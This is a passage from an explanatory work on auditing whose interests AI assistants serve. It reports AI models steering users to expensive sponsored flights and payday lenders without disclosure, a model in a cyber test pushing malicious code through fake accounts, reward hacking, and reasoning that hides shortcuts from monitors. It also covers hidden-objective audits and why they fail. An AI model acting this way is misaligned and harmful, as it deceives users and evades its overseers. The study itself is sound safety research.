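In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models almost the same job as the traveller's assistant. Each model recommended flights for a booking company that earned extra commission from a few airlines. The company's instructions suggested that the model prioritise those airlines but did not require it to. The model had to choose between two flights with comparable schedules, one sponsored and roughly twice as expensive. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in every trial, so a bias towards particular airlines could not explain the results.

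Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship |
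|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The second column counts only the replies in which the model mentioned a sponsored flight. Ranking these models by loyalty using the first column gives nearly the opposite order from using the second. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five to favour the sponsor and the least likely to mention the sponsorship. This omission may have done little harm, since it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, whereas Grok did so about 95% of the time.

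Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies, so a traveller who checked these details would have found no errors. This fits the experiments in which most people did not notice a chatbot steering them.

### What the models were weighing

Wu and colleagues also tried to infer how much each model cared about the two parties. They told the models the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), and assumed that a model's utility for a purchase was

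*U*(model) = β*U*(user) + γ*U*(company).

The user's utility falls as the price takes up more of her wealth, and the company's rises with its commission. A large β means that the model weights the user's interests heavily, and a large γ means that it weights the company's heavily. This is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning in which the form of the reward is assumed and only the weights are estimated.

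Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table*, which replicated the study, found a stronger form of this pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

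An assistant that weighed the firm's revenue against the traveller's money should respond to changes in both. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved more as if it had a standing instruction to favour certain airlines, except when users could not afford them. By Ward and colleagues' definition, this is weak evidence that it intended to earn commission. The bias served the booking company's purpose without the model needing a commercial aim of its own.

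The effect of wealth also makes the bias harder to investigate. Even without exact figures, the models inferred users' wealth from details such as occupation. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the rate for privileged users by about 17.5 points on average. A well-paid auditor who described her own circumstances could therefore be misled about how an assistant treats poorer customers.

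### What the replication confirmed

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on two OpenAI models from the original study. The open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. All ten open models favoured sponsors more often when the user seemed well off, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

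The original headline result replicated less well. Only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 before. The choice of models may explain some of the difference, but the scoring also matters a great deal. Both studies used another language model to judge the replies. When the replicators gave the same thousand replies to three different judges, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. We can safely conclude that a gentle nudge often makes released models favour a sponsor, but not that most of them do so most of the time.

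The replicators also report that their estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's basic tendency, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. The match is probably coincidental. Wu and colleagues' figures all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities, whereas the replicators' 0.81 is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%.

Small technical choices can reverse a conclusion about disclosure. In an early version of the replication, the judge could read the models' private reasoning as well as their answers. It counted the sponsorship as disclosed when the word "sponsoring" appeared in that reasoning, although the user would never have seen it. The measured concealment rate was 3%. In the final version, the open models left the sponsorship undisclosed in 72% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight.

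The most troubling result concerns users in financial distress. When instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans, the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. These counts may be somewhat high because the scoring flagged any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. The replicators put the overcount below 2% after reading thirty replies, too few to establish that figure. Wu and colleagues, who scored a similar test separately, found that GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time.

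### What a short request can do

The replicators then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request.

| Added to the user's request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
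| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations about 47-fold in the open models and to zero in the OpenAI models. Instructions from the operator helped less. Telling GPT-4o to act only for the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, but Wu and colleagues found that similar instructions usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favour the sponsor more.

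Most of the protection probably comes from taking away the model's discretion. The replicators credit the table, in which price stands out, but the request also included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone worked almost as well. An instruction to favour certain airlines matters when the model has to decide what "best" means, and here the traveller has already decided. This may also explain why asking the model to act as an independent adviser worked worst, since that changes its role but still leaves it to decide which flight is best.

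For the same reason, a traveller learns very little from the request about whom her assistant serves. A loyal assistant and a sponsor's assistant would both pick the cheaper flight, so if she thought there was a 20% chance that hers served a sponsor, she should still think so afterwards. She could learn more by first asking an open question and then asking for the table. If the assistant repeatedly answered the open question with expensive flights that had no advantage over those in the table, she would have evidence of a bias, but not of who put it there.

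The experiment favoured the user because the complete list of flights was already in the conversation, so the model could not leave any out. A real assistant usually searches for flights itself, and a neutral table would not protect the user if a sponsor had already filtered the flights. The table is also useful only if the traveller has a simple criterion, such as price. Someone looking for a good therapist, or for help with debts, may not know which criteria to compare.

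### Advertisements inside an agent's tools

The biased information may also come from outside the company that runs the assistant. AI agents look things up and make purchases with external tools, often connected through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A travel assistant might use one company's tool to search for flights and another's to find hotels. Those companies can put paid results or commission-earning links into what their tools return, even if the company running the assistant and the model's developer don't know.

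Experiments suggest that the way options are presented can influence what agents choose. Pouryousef and colleagues cite studies in which sponsored tags, list position and promotional wording changed which products and tools agents chose. Qiu and Mei cite work on shopping agents in which sellers shifted their market share by rewriting product descriptions.

Pouryousef and colleagues contacted tools across the public internet in November 2026 to find out how common such advertising is. Of 101,363 openly accessible servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. The researchers sent queries only to tools that appeared safe to call, and 226 servers returned advertisements. On about half of these, the company running the server had inserted the advertisements itself, so rules aimed at advertising networks would miss many of them.

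Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. When a query on the same subject expressed a different intent, such as buying, the tools returned substantially different advertisements, but each tool's level of disclosure stayed the same.

Even an honest label may never reach the user, because the model that reads it can leave it out of the answer. In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, models that mentioned a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard format, so that the user's software could display the label whatever the model writes. This would help when companies mark their advertisements truthfully.

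The low prevalence is reassuring, but it is a minimum, because the researchers could not inspect another 159,724 servers that required credentials. However, a link that earns commission does not prove that the tool changed its results, since a company may add such links to results it would have returned anyway.

### Reconstructing a model's reasons after an incident

Researchers planned the conflict in the sponsorship tests, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered an unplanned one in July 2026. It had set several models a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In its first report on the incident, AISI found that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In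 the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In October, AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm had resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Even under these unusual conditions, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in only nine of its 43 runs, so the conditions did not make the behaviour inevitable. Like the loan applicant, the maintainer had never agreed to deal with the model.

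Investigators wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had acted on a mistaken belief, because it often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed that, it was like Louis, who ran over a man without knowing it was his uncle, and accurate information should have stopped it. If it would have acted the same way without that belief, it was willing to harm outsiders to finish its task.

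In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, studied how the model behaved and reasoned in it, and asked the model what the evaluation covered. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Like the test of telling a travel assistant that its commission is already guaranteed, this checks whether the behaviour continues once its supposed reason is gone. The attacks continued, so a simple mistake about the facts is a less likely explanation.

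However, the replays were simulations, and a capable model may have suspected this while it worked, whatever answer it gave when asked. A test with a real victim would remove that doubt, but investigators cannot run one.

A model's answer to a question may not reflect what guides it during a long task. For example, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes correctly reported a wall and then tried to walk through it.

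According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were also invalid. It may have been rationalising what it was already inclined to do, or it may have reasoned badly, and either would make the stated belief a poor excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible when a model's grounds for the belief are so weak, but the rule would be harsh on a model with good evidence that nobody could get hurt.

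None of this requires a hidden aim. The model had a task, and the attack can be explained as a means of completing it that gave too little weight to the people in the way. The travel assistant that costs its user money while pursuing commission has the same defect.

### The developer's own assessment

Anthropic published its assessment on the same day as AISI's. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company considered the conduct severe. Anthropic's judgement is notable because a developer has an interest in blaming the test conditions.

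Anthropic had already investigated four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Automated filters selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no further incident of similar or worse severity was found. In all four cases, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a configuration error. A mistaken belief is therefore a better excuse in these cases than in AISI's test, although Anthropic still found biased reasoning in the case involving Mythos 5. Anthropic examined the model's training but could not identify a single cause. It also acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment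 this severe.

A developer can search its training records and hundreds of millions of transcripts, which users and outside evaluators could not do on their own. Even with that access, Anthropic was better able to describe the faulty reasoning than to explain its origin.

Järviniemi and colleagues report similar results in models from other providers. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

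XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic had favoured training in an earlier assessment, where it noted that biased reasoning had declined across its released models and suggested updated training environments as the reason. More replays of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test would hold back in those too.

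## Audits, self-reports and written reasoning

Watching a model in another simulation cannot establish why it behaves well there. Specialists can also search its training data, examine its internal activity, question it about its aims and read the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers test the accuracy of these methods by planting an aim in a model and having investigators look for it.

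Marks, Treutlein and colleagues established this design in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger add in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, whereas a tool for reading its internal activity could recover the objective.

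Four teams are too few to show how much the extra access helped, and the successful teams had several advantages at once. Contests between people are also hard to repeat, because participants who already know the answer can't be tested on finding it again.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached, and praising everything that Anthropic's researchers show the model while treating other people normally. Some behaviours were trained into the models with example conversations, and others with invented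 documents that described the model as behaving that way. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, with varying success.

Only some of these 14 behaviours are aims, meaning outcomes the model works towards. Winning a user's attachment is an aim, but becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on is a habit. The benchmark therefore measures how well an investigator finds hidden behaviour in general.

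The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues told it that the model it was investigating had a planted behaviour, but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens of questions and analysis, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

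| Tool available in addition to chat | What the tool does | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator writes instructions and messages and reads the replies | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues a plain text that has no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
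| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads conversations that an automated auditor has already held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's internal activity towards a pattern typical of honest answers | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. There was also something to find in every model, so the table does not show how often the investigator would have accused a blameless one.

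Users have only ordinary chat, which worked best for behaviours that appear in everyday replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. A traveller would probably do worse than 35.5%, because the investigator knew there was something to look for and could write the operator's instructions as well as the user's messages. But the traveller might get help from a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5.

### Tools that use only text and tools that look inside

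Text completion and user sampling both take the model out of the assistant's role, in which it has learned not to confess. User sampling, for instance, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and guessed the behaviour correctly in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. With chat alone, the investigator rarely found it.

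The helper in the table is another language model that writes many varied prompts for a tool and returns all the results. The investigator did much better with it. When the investigator operated the same three tools by itself, its success rate was 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat.

White-box tools work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks these lists into features, each ideally matching a recognisable theme. The *logit lens* takes activations from partway through the computation and shows which words the model would produce if it stopped there. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. *Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. To steer a model towards honesty, Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the activations behind honest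 and dishonest answers, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote.

These tools could be useful. One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the text-based tools did better, with 15 each.

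Across all 56 models, the benefit of white-box tools, which let investigators look inside a model, depended on how the researchers had trained it. Among models less resistant to confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model was trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% if it was trained on conversations. Among the more resistant models, investigators with white-box tools did three to four points worse than those with only chat.

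### Why useful evidence often failed to help

The investigator could do worse with more evidence, partly because it used its tools poorly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of a reply, it often chose words that the model would have produced anyway.

Some tools also misled the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. A confession is therefore not proof, because a method that makes a model admit more can also produce false admissions. The Petri transcripts, which came mostly from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage, distracted the investigator too. After reading them, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it otherwise would have, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to pursue ideas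 from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

An investigator can find a good clue and still miss the explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the transcripts plainly showed a model's growing enthusiasm, and the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse in the maze raised the same difficulty, since running towards the cheese is consistent with many goals.

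A better investigator could reduce all three problems. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between having evidence and using it to narrow as AI agents improve. Investigators stronger than Haiku 4.5 already exist, so its scores are not an upper limit on what audits can achieve.

### A loyalty that appears only in certain conversations

Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It did so in about 70% of such conversations on topics and in styles it had not met in training. When the user lacked those views, or the views favoured a different politician, the model almost always behaved like an ordinary assistant.

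The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, among them direct questions and prefilling, and varied what the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what kind of conversation brings the loyalty out | 0% |
| Also whom the model serves, but not what brings the loyalty out | 0 to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

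An auditor who knew when the model would misbehave, but not who would benefit, found nothing. Knowing the beneficiary helped somewhat, and direct questions then worked best. So someone who has seen a travel firm's contract with an airline can ask the firm's assistant better questions than someone with only a general suspicion of bias.

Automated audits with Petri were no better at distinguishing the trained models from untrained ones until the auditor knew everything. With that knowledge, 40 to 50% of audits brought out the behaviour in the three trained models. But the same approach produced answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of audits of the smallest untrained model. A weak model may go along with an auditor who pushes hard enough in one direction, whether or not anyone has planted a loyalty.

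Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of training conversations for anything concerning. It found planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than when they were common. Developers can use this method because they have the data, but a traveller can't, and neither can a travel firm that rents its model from another company.

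### Comparing a model with its peers

Bayesian reward inference compares a model with a copy from before its latest training. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead compare it with models from other developers, in these steps:

1. They take four open models of similar size and train a single dictionary of internal features that can describe the activity of all four.
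2. They describe a fifth model's activity as well as they can with that dictionary.
3. They train a second dictionary on whatever the first cannot describe. An aim that the fifth model has and the others lack should appear there.

To test this, they planted three odd enthusiasms in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: for a fictional brand of mousse, for Ptolemy's astronomy and for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature that matched the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. On the Mistral model, a dictionary trained on that model alone ranked its best matching feature twelfth, and one trained on a pair of models ranked its own ninth. When Wu and Che suppressed the top features while the models were writing, the planted behaviour went from appearing in every relevant answer to none. This is the causal evidence that Arghal and colleagues could not get in their maze experiment.

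The test was easier than a real audit because Wu and Che already knew which questions would bring out the enthusiasm, and they ranked the features by comparing answers that displayed it with answers that did not. An auditor with a new travel assistant would first have to find such questions, which was most of the difficulty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

Comparing a model with others also cannot reveal a feature they all share. If all five models had learned to prefer well-known airlines, the preference would count as normal. An unusual feature is not necessarily bad, either. Wu and Che found that an unmodified Qwen model framed political topics around law and order in a way the dictionary did not cover. They point out that the other four models all came from Western developers, and that a different selection might have made Qwen's framing look ordinary.

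### The same model can pass or fail

An audit's result depends on the auditor as well as the model. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario, the audited model responds, and judges score the conversation from 1 to 10. They varied the auditor's background material and measured whether the audited models cheated on impossible coding tasks, gave in to a user's bad suggestion or followed harmful instructions.

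Some auditors received a real software project to draw on, which other researchers had found makes scenarios more realistic. This cut the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one combination of auditor and model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. For the other two, the score was already near the minimum. Other auditors received records of how the audited model had behaved on a related test, and the score rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

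Most of the rise remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only a short summary of the related test, without the records. The auditors had apparently picked up an idea for a good trap and learned little about the model itself. The rise disappeared when the researchers described cheating in different terms, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

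Each combination had only about 20 runs, but differences of several points on a ten-point scale are too large to ignore. A developer that reports a low score has shown that its model behaved well with one auditor and one set of materials. The same model could have scored much higher with a different auditor or different materials.

### Hidden instructions in innocent answers

An unusual method for finding intentions uses only a model's answers. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told an assistant in hidden instructions that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but would have no opportunity to do so and should therefore be helpful and honest. The assistant answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Amram discarded any answer that looked suspicious, so the rest resembled a normal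 assistant's.

Amram then turned to a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. For each answer *x*, the method calculates

Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | *h*₁) − log P(*x* | *h*₂).

Here *h*₁ is a short description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm its user, *h*₂ describes an ordinary assistant, and P is the probability the base model gives to the answer after reading the description. A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable after the first description as after the second. One answer is very weak evidence, so Amram added the scores of 30 answers.

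The secretly hostile assistant's answers had a higher total than an ordinary assistant's in 94% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When Amram instead asked language models which instructions lay behind the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 48% and the model that had written them scored 36%. Comparing totals still gave 82% with a base model from a different developer, so a consumer group could in principle try this method on answers collected from a commercial assistant.

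The group would need to start with good suspicions. Given six possible sets of instructions, the method chose the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vague description, saying only that the assistant had a hidden intention, also picked out an assistant whose instructions were to love owls, so it seems to have detected mainly that the assistant had some special instructions. Amram also found that the totals overstate the evidence, and that correcting them requires running the audited model under each suspected instruction.

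The assistant also probably did not intend any harm. In separate tests where it did have an opportunity to cause harm, it behaved no worse than usual. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it would not count as intending to hurt anyone, since none of its choices depended on hurting someone. The base model detected a trace of the instructions. That could still be useful to the traveller, who would like to know whether her assistant's instructions mention a sponsor.

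### Whether planted aims resemble natural ones

All these success rates are for finding aims that researchers deliberately put into a model. Aims that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

Planted aims may be easier to find than aims that emerge during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model in ways that white-box tools can often detect. An aim that emerged gradually from millions of varied examples might be spread across more of the model. The traveller's assistant, for example, might have come to favour completed bookings through thousands of small adjustments, none of which concerned bookings in particular.

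But researchers also make planted aims artificially hard to detect. They train models not to confess, and Lamerton and Roger trained theirs to behave normally in situations that closely resembled the dangerous ones. A fault that arises naturally may not be hidden in these ways. Cheng and colleagues needed only posts from an internet forum to show that released models side with the user too readily.

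Audit success depends heavily on how the behaviours were planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future commercial model.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that narrow training can damage a model. In one earlier collection, researchers had trained models to answer only "yes" or "no", and when asked to explain a decision, such a model gave no reason. An auditor's failure on such a model is weak evidence of how well the same method would work on a healthy one.

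For their own experiment, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a model that answered medical questions. One version was quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third gave Asian patients low doses. Like the loan applicant, these patients could be treated unfairly without knowing it. The researchers trained many variants, kept 163 that reliably showed their bias, and had an AI auditor investigate each one.

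The results were mixed on whether damage to a model makes it harder to audit. Among variants with the racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in an internal readout (a correlation of 0.49). Among variants with the gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability showed fewer signs (−0.40). All three white-box tools that the researchers tried helped uncover the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. The correlations may have other causes, but the results suggest that a simple correction is unlikely to convert a success rate on planted aims into one for natural aims.

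Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden aim depends on how often the method detects one when it exists.

| Success rate of the audit | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 58.0% (the best tool in AuditBench) | 9.5% |
| 35.5% (ordinary chat) | 13.9% |
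| 22.2% (the average for the hardest models) | 16.3% |

Even the best of these methods only halves the original suspicion, and whether its success rate applies to a released model is the question in dispute. The rates are more useful for comparing tools on the same models, which is the purpose of Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark.

### What a model's own word is worth

Questioning a model would be far simpler than any of this if its answers were reliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make them more reliable. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the exchanges contained hidden aims.

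Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks, with a hidden aim in its instructions and orders to keep that aim strictly confidential. In one task, which closely resembles the traveller's situation, the model had to book flights for conference visitors, and its hidden aim was to use only American Airlines, even though that airline's flights were far more expensive. In another, it worked as a tutor with the hidden aim of getting the student's email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had been pursuing a hidden objective.

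They scored its answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the model's admissions that were true, and *R* is the share of cases with a hidden aim in which the model admitted it. The ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden aim, so its score was 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and at most 1% of models without a hidden aim admitted to one.

The researchers also tried to find out what the aim was. They divided each aim into three details, interviewed the model ten times, and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five interviews. The trained model revealed 28% of the details on the worst task and 100% on the best, while the ordinary model revealed none. Adding an innocent cover story to the instructions did not change the result on three of the four tasks.

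Prefilling held up less well against a cover story. Li and colleagues wrote the opening words of a confession for Claude Sonnet 4, which had received no special training, and the model completed the confession with every detail of its aim. When it had a cover story, it gave that story in almost every interview, and the details recovered fell by 40 to 48% on three tasks.

Surprisingly, training a model to admit mistakes about biology led it to reveal a secret instruction about airlines. Further experiments suggest that the training affected its honesty more broadly. The effect largely disappeared if the model had practised admitting only mistakes that the researchers had written for it, rather than ones it had learned to make itself. The effect also depended on the model admitting that it had said things it believed were false, whether or not they actually were.

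The model may also have confessed partly because training made it less obedient. It had been told to keep its aim confidential, so every honest admission broke an instruction. In a separate test, the trained model followed the operator's instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues think lower obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

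The main limitation is that all the hidden aims were in the model's instructions. The model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had managed to do it. Aims that arise in training are harder to detect this way, because a model might pursue them without being able to describe them. Li and colleagues expect the method to become more useful as models get better at describing themselves. The training also left the model just as likely as before to carry out its hidden aim.

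An assistant's denial that it favours any airline gives the traveller almost no evidence, since an ordinary model would deny it if instructed to. An admission is stronger evidence, especially if she gets the same details in several separate conversations. But it is not proof, because models have also confessed falsely under honesty steering. She cannot give the assistant the honesty training herself, and a firm that profits from concealment has no reason to do so.

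### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it without asking the model anything. If the travel assistant wrote that it would put a flight first because the airline pays commission, investigators would learn more from that sentence than from fifty bookings in which no conflict arose. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, auditors who could only talk to the medical models did best on the variants whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

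The written reasoning can also influence what a model does. Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence to it usually changed a model's next move in a maze. But a sentence that affects a decision may not be an honest or complete account of it, and training can make the account worse.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, done while preparing that model but not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

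Someone who looked for shortcuts only in the reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the beginning and more than one in three at the end, while the falling number of mentions suggested that the model was improving. This result comes from one small run. But in a similar Google run where the training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

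This kind of concealment does not require a plan to deceive. Training lowers the probability of whatever it penalises, and it can remove a sentence about a shortcut more easily than the shortcut itself. If a travel firm penalised its assistant for mentioning commission, the assistant might stop mentioning it but still put the sponsored flight first.

Some models can also control their written reasoning when instructed to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant test did not yet exist. More generally, visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

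Written reasoning that openly states a bad aim is therefore still strong evidence of bad intent, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence of good intent, and probably getting weaker. Outsiders cannot tell from the text whether a penalty has shaped it, so they depend on the developer's disclosures about training and on outside reviews of them.

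## Declared purposes, labels and outside reviews

Few travellers will audit a model or see its training data. Most read what a travel firm says about its assistant, and perhaps what a regulator or an independent reviewer says about the firm. Anyone can write "we put our customers first" on a website, so it helps to ask what a dishonest company would have to do to get the same statement or review.

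### Signals and what they cost

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, use the term *trustworthiness cue* for any information in a system that can affect how far people trust it. An accuracy figure, a certificate and an attractive design can all be cues. A cue is warranted if it meets three conditions:

- The company uses it truthfully.
- It reflects something that makes the system worth trusting.
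- It leads the intended users to trust the system about as much as it deserves.

A cue can reflect intention, as well as ability and a sound process. Liao and Sundar's term for intention is "intention benevolence", which covers what the makers built the system for and which protections, such as privacy, they meant it to have.

They apply the conditions to an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses. Patients trust it partly because it looks sleek, so their trust fails the second condition. An explanation of a diagnosis may meet the third condition for a doctor, who can check the reasoning, but may fail it for a patient who assumes that any program that can explain itself is competent.

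The app's makers signal their intentions with documents about its intended use and a certificate from the company's internal review board. Liao and Sundar think patients can reasonably rely on that certificate, but they assume from the start that the company is honest. A dishonest company could appoint a board of its own employees and have it certify anything. Liao and Sundar also consider user control a fairly good sign of the makers' intentions. But the makers of a travel assistant could let a traveller choose her seat, meals and type of hotel, and still sell the top place in the ranking.

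Liao and Sundar recommend guarding against deception with "expensive" cues, an idea they take from evolutionary research on signals. An animal's signal of strength is reliable if a weak animal could not produce it. Their definition of "expensive" is looser and includes any investment a company must make to present a cue believably, such as thorough documentation. Such an investment is weak evidence of intent if honest and dishonest companies would have to invest the same amount.

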